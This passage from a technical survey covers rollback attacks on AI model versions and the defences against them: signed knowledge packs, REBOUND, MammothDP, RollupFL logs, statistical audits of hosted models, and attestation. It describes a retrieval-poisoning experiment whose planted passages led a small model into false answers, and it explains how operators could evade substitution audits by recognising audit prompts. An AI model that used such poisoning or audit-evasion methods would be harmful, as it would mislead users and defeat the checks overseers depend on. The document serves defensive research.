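All these attacks are split views, and clients can stop them by comparing digests and leaving the round if the digests differ. The clients have to sign their messages, as in Fortress, because the messages pass through the server. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the server could still send the same malicious model to every client.

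Flamingo, a secure aggregation protocol that Ma, Woods and colleagues presented in 2023, offers a defence in which clients don't have to compare digests. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients shares a secret from which both compute the same random-looking mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum. Flamingo's defence mixes the model's digest into the mask. In simplified form, clients i and j compute

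mᵢⱼ = F(sᵢⱼ, t, H(M)),

where sᵢⱼ is their shared secret, t is the round, M is the model and F is a function whose output looks random. If i has version 5 and j has version 3, their masks differ and don't cancel. The server receives a meaningless sum instead of the target's update.

Neither defence would catch a server that sent one old model to everyone, because the clients would all report the same digest and the masks would all cancel. A dishonest server can gain from doing this. Pasquini and colleagues describe earlier work by Lam and colleagues, in which the server sends the same parameters in every round and uses the differences between the sums to separate the clients' contributions. This works only if the server knows who took part in each round and the clients train on the same data every time.

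A client that remembers the digest of the last model it received would notice an exact repeat. But in large systems, most clients probably take part only once, so they have no earlier digest to compare. A public log with an entry for each round would help them, because a monitor could raise an alert when a digest appeared twice. The server could avoid that alert by slightly changing one parameter.

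Checking the training step would be more reliable. Some protocols let clients verify the sum of the updates and compute the next model from it themselves. A client with the previous model and a verified sum could detect an old model, even a slightly altered one, because it wouldn't match the result. But the client would have to follow every round, which is too much to expect of a phone that takes part once.

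## Controlled tests of rollback checks and audit records

Most of the protections described so far rest on proofs and design arguments. Four research groups have built related systems and measured how they perform. Only one tested whether a device would accept an outdated but correctly signed file, and that file contained documents, not model weights.

### Signed knowledge packs on a Raspberry Pi

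An offline assistant can receive new information without new weights. The device searches a local collection of documents for passages that match the user's question, and a language model uses those passages to write an answer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the collection and its search index a knowledge pack. They tested packs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small four-core computer, and used software to cut it off from the network. Their pack contained 950 Wikipedia passages.

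Each pack has a signed manifest with the digests of its files, a sequence number, an expiry date and the name of the signing key. The manifest also names the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so the device can search the text. The device stores the publisher's current key, an older key the publisher has revoked, and the sequence number of the installed pack.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared two verification programs. The basic program checks that the digests match and that any key on the device verifies the signature. The layered program accepts only the key that the manifest names, and only if the publisher hasn't revoked it. It also requires a sequence number higher than the installed one, an expiry date in the future and the right embedding model. The researchers gave both programs a valid update, nine attack packs and a pack with false content.

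| Pack offered | Basic program | Layered program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected: number not higher |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected: number not higher |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected: expired |
| Pack for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected: incompatible |
| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected: key revoked |
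| Signed with the revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected: signature fails |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| False content, validly signed | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic program accepted six of the nine attack packs, including the older one. This was predictable because the program never reads the sequence number. The researchers chose which attacks to include, so the result does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

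For the valid pack, the basic program took a median of 4.53 milliseconds and the layered program took 4.55. The extra checks only compare a few short values, so they should add about as little time for model weights. The total time would be much longer for weights, however, because it includes hashing the files. The test hashed two files that were already in memory, whereas hashing a large model can take minutes.

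The first layered program that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis wrote had a flaw. It accepted a signature from any key on the device, then checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest. An attacker with the revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest and pass both checks. The researchers found the flaw during a review, corrected it and repeated all the tests. As with the go-tuf flaw, ordinary updates would never have revealed it, because an honest publisher names the key that it used.

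### What the Raspberry Pi tests assumed

The layered program's results depend on five assumptions that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list but didn't test:

- An attacker can't reset the stored sequence number.
- The device authenticates changes to its list of trusted and revoked keys.
- The device keeps a separate sequence number for each pack.
- The device loads exactly the bytes that it verified.
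- A crash during installation can't leave the pack and the stored number out of step.

The first assumption matters most for rollback, because restoring an old disk image would reset the number along with the pack. The fourth assumption would fail if someone could swap the files between verification and loading.

The researchers didn't try a freeze attack, which they acknowledge a sequence number can't detect. They also created the signing key on the device for convenience, though a real publisher would never keep it there. They measured whether the device accepted the older pack but not how its answers changed, so the test doesn't estimate the harm.

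Both researchers are affiliated with securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this field. They say they worked independently of any product, and have published their code and data so others can repeat the tests. They found no earlier peer-reviewed study of rollback attacks on document collections of this kind.

### When the newest pack is the bad one

The pack with false content shows the limit of version checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had answered correctly. For each one, they wrote five short passages that each repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack, gave the pack a higher sequence number and signed it with the publisher's current key.

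Both programs accepted the pack, and the model answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave another answer to one. The system normally refuses to answer when the best passage isn't similar enough to the question, but the planted passages easily passed this test because they repeated the question. Further checks compared each answer with the passages used to produce it and stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. The planted passages amounted to 15.8% of the original collection, and the researchers didn't look for the smallest number that would work.

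A device that has installed this pack should return to the previous one, but the layered program would block this unless the publisher signed the old documents again with a higher number. If the publisher is slow or unreachable, the operator needs another safe way to go back.

### Why the audit log can't be separate

REBOUND, built by Burke and colleagues, gives the operator such a way. It protects programs that run in a trusted execution environment and store their files on a disk that an attacker may control. Earlier systems seal the current state together with the value of a monotonic counter and reject any state with an older value. Burke and colleagues explain why simply adding an audit log and a list of earlier releases, both kept on ordinary storage, to such a system fails.

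Suppose an operator has run versions 1 to 5 of a model. An administrator removes version 3 from the list of permitted releases after learning that it has a weakness. Version 5 then crashes, and the administrator looks for an earlier release to restore.

1. The administrator's software requests the list from storage.
2. The attacker returns a list from before the removal, with the seal that it had at the time.
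3. The software can't demand that this seal match the current counter, because old records naturally have old counter values. It checks the list against its own old seal, and the two match.
4. The administrator sees version 3 on the list and chooses it. The attacker supplies the files of version 3, which also match their old seal.

Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack, because the attacker first rolls back the information that the administrator uses to choose a version. It works because the newest seal covers only the current files and does not record which releases came before or which ones the operator has withdrawn.

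A second weakness of the simple design is that the application writes its own audit log, so a faulty or malicious application can leave out entries, reorder them or misdescribe what it did. The layer that seals the files detects changes to them but doesn't record who ordered a change or why, so an auditor can't trace the change to its cause.

### How REBOUND returns to an earlier version

REBOUND moves these records into a reference monitor, a trusted service that runs separately from the application and must approve every change. The monitor maintains three append-only hash trees. One contains the digest of every version, another the named sets of versions that an administrator can restore, and the third the audit log. The monitor hashes the three roots together:

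R = H(R_V ‖ R_S ‖ R_L)

The monitor then seals the root R with the current counter value. Whenever it reads a record from storage, however old, it requires a proof that leads to the current R. This stops the second-order attack, because an outdated list leads to a different root.

To withdraw version 3, the monitor adds a tombstone, an entry that marks the version as ineligible. As in a public log, the original entry for version 3 keeps its valid inclusion proof, so before any rollback the monitor must confirm that the chosen version has no tombstone under the current R. To do so, it must either use a data structure that can also prove an entry is absent or search all the entries itself. Once the tombstone is in place, the operator can delete version 3's files and keep the evidence that they existed.

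Suppose the five releases and the withdrawal have each raised the counter by one, bringing it to 6. The administrator now asks to restore version 4.

1. The monitor records the request in the audit log, with the administrator's identity and reason.
2. It checks that the administrator has the necessary approvals and that version 4 has no tombstone.
3. It verifies the digest d₄ against the current R and checks that the stored files match d₄.
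4. It adds a new entry that makes d₄ the current version and points back to the original entry for version 4.
5. It records that the rollback is complete, seals the new root with the number 7 and raises the counter to 7.

The device returns to an older model while the counter and the log both move forward. An auditor can follow the pointer in step 4 to distinguish this return from an ordinary update. The result is similar to a publisher reissuing version 4 as version 6, except that the operator makes the decision and doesn't need the publisher's signing key.

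A crash during step 5 could allow the repeated-crash attack on monotonic counters described earlier, because the monitor saves the sealed root before it raises the counter. REBOUND therefore raises the counter by two after any crash, from 6 to 8, which makes every state prepared for 7 useless. Burke and colleagues adopted this method from an earlier system called Ariadne. After a crash, storage may still contain several candidate states, or none that matches the counter. Burke and colleagues expect administrators to use the sealed history to decide what to restore, and leave detailed rules for future work.

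REBOUND supports its protections with an informal security argument rather than staged attacks. The argument assumes that the hardware counter can't go backwards and that the monitor's code is correct. A public log would have independent witnesses, but REBOUND relies on that one counter, so an attacker who could reset it would defeat the system. Recent trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD don't include such a counter, so the operator has to add a security chip or use an outside counter service.

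A dishonest administrator can still order a return to any version without a tombstone, or put tombstones on good versions so that nobody can restore them. Afterwards, the log would show who was responsible. To prevent the damage, Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three administrators to approve each tombstone, but they didn't build this.

### What REBOUND cost in GitLab

Burke and colleagues measured the overhead in GitLab CI, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software. They used three programs: SQLite, a database with about 300,000 lines of code; llama2.c, a small program that runs language models; and a ten-line program for comparison. Each release consisted of 5 to 25 objects, such as packaged programs and configuration files. They ran each job ten times and averaged the results.

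Building and releasing SQLite took about 220 seconds without REBOUND and 230 with it. For the other two programs, REBOUND added less than a second. A rollback took about 20 seconds, including less than one second for REBOUND.

Separate measurements suggest that operations slow down as the history gets longer. After about 100 releases of 25 objects each, every operation took 0.5 to 1 second per object, and Burke and colleagues say this figure can be multiplied for larger releases. By that rule, restoring a 25-object release would take 12.5 to 25 seconds, which could more than double the time a rollback takes. They attribute the delay mainly to their hash-tree library, which limits how often the monitor can seal a new root. Even with no history, an update took up to 400 milliseconds per object, compared with the 40 milliseconds they cite for Nimble, which doesn't support authorised rollbacks.

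The operator also has to store the old versions. In the storage test, the system kept ten recovery points of about 100 megabytes each. Ten sets of weights for a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B would take about 8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The tests covered software releases, and Burke and colleagues don't report restoring an earlier set of model weights.

### What an attacker gains from a restored privacy budget

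In REBOUND's setting, an old version is dangerous because of its flaws, whereas in *MammothDP* the old state is dangerous because it contains a privacy budget that the system has since used. The system trains decision trees on sensitive records, such as health data, and adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was included.

The parameter ε measures how much a result may reveal. Consider two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For any set S of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

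Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, ignoring δ. Each further result uses up more of the total ε that the data owners have allowed.

An attacker who controls the server can save the system's sealed state before a training run and restore it afterwards. The system then finds its budget unspent and repeats the run with fresh noise. If the noise in a single result has standard deviation σ, the average of k results has noise of only

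σ / √k.

After 100 runs, the noise falls to a tenth of its original size. If each run has ε = 0.1, simply adding the losses gives a total of 10, and the factor in the definition rises from 1.11 to about 22,000. The guarantee is then worthless, even though every run followed the rules.

The attacker may not need the results. In a simplified demonstration, the researchers trained hundreds of models on two tiny datasets that differed by one record and measured only the training time. An attacker could use this to recognise 29% of the runs on one dataset while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the runs on the other. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 should limit the 29% to about 0.22%. The researchers had not yet removed the training program's timing differences when they ran this test.

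ElephantDP, an earlier system, protects the privacy budget against rollback but records each run only after the computation has finished. An attacker can time a training run, stop it before it saves anything, and start again. The attacker never receives a result but can collect any number of timings this way.

### How MammothDP ties the model to its history

*MammothDP* closes this gap by recording the run before the training starts. It uses a hash chain, which combines each batch of input data with the hash of everything before it. In simplified form,

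hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th batch. The newest hash is stored in protected memory that the attacker can't roll back, such as a security chip. The sealed file on disk contains the model, the remaining budget and the hash that was current when the system saved the file.

1. When new data arrive, the system opens the sealed file and compares its hash with the one in protected memory. If they differ, it stops or begins crash recovery.
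2. It adds the new batch to the chain and writes the new hash to protected memory.
3. It trains the model and deducts the cost from the budget.
4. It seals the new model, budget and hash together in one file.

If the attacker restores an older file, its hash doesn't match the protected hash. He also can't combine an old budget with a newer model, because one seal covers both. A crash between steps 2 and 4 also leaves a mismatch. The system then uses Memoir's method to recover, and repeats the training only if the same batch, added to the old hash, produces the protected hash.

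A repeated run must produce the same noise as the original, or the attacker could cause crashes to get more samples. Each data owner therefore contributes random numbers when the system is set up, and the system derives a fixed seed from them. The attacker could still crash and repeat one run many times to measure its duration more precisely, so the design also needs training code that takes the same time whatever the data contain.

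The chain offers no authorised rollback like REBOUND's. If an operator wanted to return to an earlier model after training on bad data, restoring the old file would also restore the old budget. The operator would have to restore the model but keep the lower budget, because nobody can take back results that have already left the system.

The researchers timed this protection on servers with Intel and AMD trusted execution environments. Setting it up took 0.5 seconds, and each training call and each recovery from an ordinary crash took 5 seconds. Authenticating the participants and confirming that their messages were new took nearly all of this time. Sealing or opening the file took about a thousandth of a second. An analysis tool ran each component of the training code on 100 random inputs and found no data-dependent timing differences.

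These measurements show that the protection adds tolerable overhead and can recover from a crash. The researchers didn't test an attempt to restore an old file, so the evidence that the protection withstands an attacker is their security analysis. The hash chain also protects only the copy inside the system. If the trained model leaves the server, anyone with an old copy can keep running it.

### RollupFL's logging and blockchain scores

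The other three systems record versions so that a machine can refuse the wrong one. In *RollupFL*, Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026) instead studied records that an auditor reads after federated training. They wanted to identify which clients had sent harmful updates, and to learn whether a blockchain helps more than an ordinary server log.

In the simulation, 50 clients trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. In each of 20 rounds, the server chose 20 clients at random. Between 10% and 30% of the clients were malicious. Some malicious clients multiplied their updates by −1, which pushed the model in the wrong direction. Others sent exaggerated updates to make the model misclassify images involving the digit 0.

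Each log entry contains the client, the round, the time and a hash of the update. With the blockchain, the client also signs its update, and the server writes the hash and signature to the ledger. After each round, the server links the entries to the new model:

Hₜ = H(Hₜ₋₁ ‖ h(Aₜ) ‖ h(θₜ₊₁)),

where Aₜ is the set of entries for round t and θₜ₊₁ is the model that results. The table gives the scores with 30% malicious clients. The times are for a server that simply averages the updates, which took 44.4 milliseconds per round without any audit.

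| Type of record | Attribution | "Tamper detection" | Milliseconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0.65 | 0.58 | 50.0 |
| Blockchain | 0.95 | 0.92 | 136.7 |

Chowdhury and colleagues report a tamper-detection score of 0.92 for the blockchain and 0.58 for the other record. They define the score as the share of malicious updates that the auditor detects, although in their goals tamper detection means noticing that someone has changed a log entry. They don't report a test in which anyone altered, deleted or replaced an entry, so the scores don't show how well either record resists tampering.

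A blockchain has no obvious way to detect malicious updates either. A malicious client signs its update with a valid key, and the ledger stores it. The auditor still has to examine the update and decide whether it looks malicious, for instance because it points in the opposite direction from the others. The same examination should work on an ordinary log. Chowdhury and colleagues describe no detection method specific to the blockchain that would explain the difference.

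The attribution score, which is the share of malicious clients that the auditor identifies from the records, has a similar problem. Signatures help prove that a client sent an update if the client later denies it. But the experiment assumes stable identities and secure connections, so an honest server's log should also show who sent each update. The paper doesn't report how often the auditor accuses honest clients. If 30% of the 50 clients were malicious, an auditor who accused all 50 would score 1.0 for attribution while wrongly accusing 35.

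Ordinary logging added about 6 milliseconds per round, and the blockchain added about 92, mostly for writing to the ledger. Chowdhury and colleagues don't name the blockchain, but they probably used a private or simulated ledger, since Bitcoin takes about ten minutes to add a block. If the server's operator controlled every copy of a private ledger, the ledger would offer little more protection than the operator's own log.

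Neither record made the attacks less successful, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They rely on the rule that combines the updates to do that. The main reason to keep records outside the server is that the server may be dishonest, but their experiment included only malicious clients, not a malicious server.

The chain of hashes records the model that each round produces, but not the model that each client receives at the start of the next. A server could therefore roll back one client by sending it an old model while recording the correct one. If clients included a digest of the model they received in their signed entries, an auditor would see that one client's digest differed from the others'.

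### The attack that is missing

These tests show that version checks and audit records can add little overhead, but provide much less evidence that the protections work against an attacker. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran the only rollback attack, against a device whose stored sequence number was intact. Burke and colleagues timed authorised rollbacks, *MammothDP* timed ordinary training and crash recovery, and Chowdhury and colleagues attacked the training process.

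None of these studies gave a device an older, correctly signed set of model weights to see whether it would run them. Nor did anyone test whether a monitor would notice the change from the logs. The version check would probably give the same result for weights as for documents, because it compares the same kind of number. Whether a monitor would notice is harder to predict, because it depends on how quickly devices report, who reads the reports and whether the attacker can interfere with them.

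A suitable experiment could use the five versions from the running example. The researchers would install version 5 on several devices and offer each device version 3 with its original signature and inclusion proof. They would repeat the attack after restoring an old disk image, with an outdated log head, and on a new device with no stored version. In each case, they would record whether version 3 ran, whether a monitor raised an alert and how long the alert took. They would then try to exploit a flaw that version 4 had fixed, to measure what an attacker gained from the rollback. The experiment should also include authorised returns to version 4, because operators would soon ignore a monitor that flagged every legitimate rollback.

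## Statistical audits of models served over the internet

When the operator of a hosted model logs version 5 but runs version 3, users have no files to check against the log. An auditor who sees only the model's text output can still test whether the answers look like version 5's. Such tests usually work when the server substitutes another model on every request, but they often fail when it substitutes the previous release on only a few.

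### What the auditor tests

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. An honest server can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. The auditor has to test whether a set of answers could plausibly have come from the stated model.

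Let P₅(y | x) be the probability that version 5 gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the server gives it. The auditor tests the hypothesis that

Q(y | x) = P₅(y | x) for every prompt x.

An operator who secretly uses version 3 for a share q of the requests produces a mixture:

Q(y | x) = (1 − q) · P₅(y | x) + q · P₃(y | x).

The smaller q is, the closer the mixture comes to version 5 and the more answers the auditor needs.

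The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the hypothesis is true. An auditor who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so daily audits of an honest operator would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The test's power is the share of real substitutions it detects. If the power is also 5%, the test is useless, because it raises an alarm equally often whether or not the operator has substituted the model.

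### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for open models, whose weights the auditor can run locally.

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the server once.
2. The auditor's own copy of the stated model answers each prompt 100 times, with the same settings.
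3. The auditor scores every answer. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so a surprising answer scores high.
4. For each prompt, the auditor calculates where the server's answer falls among the local ones: r = (L + U · E) / 100. L is the number of local answers with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
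5. If both models are the same, the values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² gives a small p-value.

This invented example uses only five prompts. For one prompt, 60 local answers score lower than the server's, 4 score the same, and U is 0.5, so r = (60 + 0.5 × 4) / 100 = 0.62. The table shows all five values of r for an honest server and for one that runs version 3.

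| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| Server runs version 5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.020 |
| Server runs version 3 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.629 |

With five prompts, the auditor would raise an alarm if ω² exceeded about 0.45. Version 3 fails because its answers are consistently improbable under version 5. An old version could pass if its answers were too improbable on some prompts and too probable on others, because the two effects might cancel out when the auditor combines the prompts.

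Zhu and colleagues tested the method on quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. They averaged the test's statistical power over shares of substituted answers ranging from none to all. With 4-bit weights, the average was 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Llama-3.2-3B. With 8-bit weights, it was about 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, no better than chance. When the operator had added a hidden jailbreaking prompt, the averages were higher, from 0.86 to 0.90.

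They also tried it on commercial services, where it raised an alarm in 96% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B served by Nebius and 99% for the same model served by Novita. These alarms don't identify what differed, and the cause can be trivial. An older method, the model equality test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares two sets of answers position by position. It flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and after the researchers restored it, the rate fell to 21%.

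### Compressed copies, random mixing and evasion

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting model substitution, mostly on compressed copies of the original model. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each, were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, which is about chance. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work that compared unrelated models.

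Asking the model for its name was no better. The researchers asked several models 500 times each. The answers usually named the right family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer. The operator can also instruct the model to give a false name. Even without that instruction, versions 3 and 5 of the same model would probably give the same family name.

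Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama-3-70B correctly answered 78.2% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. An old version may score noticeably lower if the update improved the model's knowledge, but not if the update only closed a security hole.

The model equality test had some success with larger models, but it did no better than chance when the compressed copy supplied a random 20% of the answers. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 even when the compressed copy supplied every answer.

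An operator can also recognise the audit. If the auditor uses a public benchmark, the server can send those questions to version 5 and everything else to version 3. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a simple lookup list defeats any audit limited to a known set of questions. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the operator works them out. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because it sends ordinary prompts and never repeats one. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against an operator who knows the method and uses the genuine model only for the prompts most likely to expose the substitute.

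The strongest software method in the comparison by Cai and colleagues uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These reveal much more about the model than the text does, but many services don't provide them, and they vary slightly with hardware and software. The auditor also needs the stated model's weights to interpret them.

### Separating substitution from honest settings

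Honest operators run the same model in different ways. They choose a temperature, which controls how strongly the server favours likely tokens, and may penalise repetition or add their own instructions. Any of these choices can change the answers enough to trigger an alarm.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these choices from partial substitution. Their idea is that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few individual answers that the stated model finds very surprising. The auditor again needs a local copy of the model, which calculates a score for each answer at temperature T:

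z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution. An answer exactly as surprising as expected scores 0.

The auditor chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the common shift, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and used the most lenient threshold that any setting required. Depending on the model and type of request, the threshold allowed five to eight surprising answers out of 200.

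In one of this study's tests, a server that was supposed to run Qwen3.8-27B took some answers from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers collected the old release's answers from an outside provider and the developer's own platform, then mixed them with answers they generated from the new release. The table gives the power with 200 requests, except in the last column.

| Source of substituted answers | Answer length | 5% old | 10% old | 25% old | 10% old, 400 requests |
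|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release, outside provider | Short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Old release, developer's platform | Short | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Old release, outside provider | Long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Old release, developer's platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Long | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

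DeepSeek is an unrelated model, so for it "old" in the column headings means "substituted". The previous release was harder to detect than any other substitute in the study. With long answers, detection depended almost entirely on who served that release. The test caught 10% substitution in 69% of audits when the outside provider served it, but never when the developer's platform did. The two services presumably used different settings, so an operator might be able to hide an old version by choosing its settings carefully.

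The study tests substitution rates only up to 25%, whereas a rollback would often affect every answer. More old answers should make detection easier, but they also influence the temperature the auditor chooses. If every answer comes from version 3, adjusting the temperature may remove part of the difference between versions along with the honest variation. The test's power at 100% substitution could therefore be lower than the trend in the table suggests.

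The test rarely raised false alarms on 26 ordinary honest services, 17 for the Qwen model and 9 for Gemma-4-31B, and the highest rate was 6.9%. These low rates depended on simulating the right settings. When the simulations left out repetition and similar penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers. The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

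Mei and colleagues also tried adapted versions of the rank-based test and the model equality test on short answers. Neither test ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests when its threshold was high enough to tolerate the same honest settings. So the power that Zhu and colleagues measured holds only when the auditor knows the server's settings. An audit with the new method cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

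### Auditing closed models

Only the developer has the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Luna, so an outside auditor can't run a local copy and needs trusted samples instead. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) collect these samples from the developer's official service and use them to audit relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models.

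The method uses five prompts that ask the model to choose at random from a short list, for example of numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each item, and these differences serve as a fingerprint. The auditor collects 1,000 official answers to each prompt, then 50 answers from the relay. A chi-squared test compares the two sets for each prompt, and a formula that gives most weight to the strongest differences combines the five results into a single p-value.

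Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for every other and ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 combinations. The average p-value was below 0.005 in every combination, which is possible only if at least 90% of the audits had p-values under 0.05. The models included two pairs of successive releases, GLM-5.2 and 5.3, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, so the test caught at least 90% of complete rollbacks in both pairs. This is the strongest evidence so far that an auditor can detect a full rollback from text alone, but it applies only if the relay leaves the other settings unchanged. Configuration changes sometimes triggered an alarm even when the relay served the right model.

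Rolling back a model wouldn't necessarily save a relay's operator money. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost at least twice as much as its successor, and the two GLM releases cost the same. The operator would need another motive for either rollback, such as restoring a known weakness.

Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs the researchers report. A customer could audit a relay every day at that price, but a relay that recognised the five prompts could pass every time. Mixing substituted answers with genuine ones also makes an audit more expensive, because it needs more queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another audit based on random choices, and estimates that the number of queries rises roughly in inverse proportion to the share of substituted answers. Detecting a 10% share would take about three times as many queries as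 detecting a 30% share. At 30%, that audit had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% on pairs of models that differed by a sufficient margin.

None of this helps if the developer rolls back the model, because the official service used as the reference is then the one being audited. The auditor can compare it only with its own past behaviour.

### Watching for unannounced changes

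In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) spent more than four months monitoring 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the answer. They compared each day's averages with the next day's.

Researchers found 37 suspected changes that providers hadn't disclosed, 34 of them in open models. Their method can detect a single step of further training, and hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It also needs log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway. When the researchers asked four providers about changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

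A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the server normally returns the same token every time, but for these prompts it returns sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the server then returns the same token each time. If the model is unchanged, three samples of an evenly tied prompt would still match by chance a quarter of the time. The test therefore uses five prompts, since all five would produce matching samples by chance in only about one check in a thousand.

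A 23-day audit found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different and newer model. Although this was not a rollback, customers who didn't read the changelog still received a different model from the one they requested.

These methods detect any change, so an ordinary update also triggers an alarm. A release log would help the auditor interpret it. In the running example, a change on day 120 matches the release of version 5, but a change on day 130 matches no new log entry. If the auditor had also kept answers from days 60 to 90, when version 3 was current, they could check whether the server had returned to its earlier behaviour. An auditor who began only after the rollback would see no change.

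### Linking a running model to the log

Remote attestation could replace this statistical evidence with a direct check of the digest. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this would work when the weights are secret and the server is open-source.

1. The operator starts the server program in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware records a hash of the program, called a measurement.
2. The program loads the weights, computes their digest and adds it to the evidence that the hardware will sign.
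3. The user sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the digest and this number, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The user verifies the signature and checks that the measurement belongs to a server program that independent experts have reviewed.
5. The user compares the digest with the newest authorised entry in the release log.

If the server runs version 3, the report contains d₃. Steps 1 to 4 succeed because the hardware has correctly identified an authentic model. Only step 5 reveals the rollback, and only if the user has an up-to-date copy of the log. The developer of a closed model could take part without revealing the weights, because the user needs only the digest.

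The user must also know that the answers come from the machine that produced the report. Otherwise the operator could show a report from a server running version 5 but answer queries from another running version 3. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by attaching to each answer a signed statement covering the model's digest, the user's input and the output. Its server hashes the weights only once, at startup, and reuses the digest, so the user has to trust the program not to switch models afterwards.

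That trust depends on the program's source code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. Somebody has to audit the source, and others must be able to build exactly the same program from it to check that the measurement matches the audited code. The user also relies on the hardware maker, whose keys sign the reports, and on the software that checks those reports. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the list of approved measurements must be fresh. Otherwise an attacker could use the second-order rollback attack here too, by presenting an old list that still approves a flawed server program.

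Cai and colleagues measured the cost in speed with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

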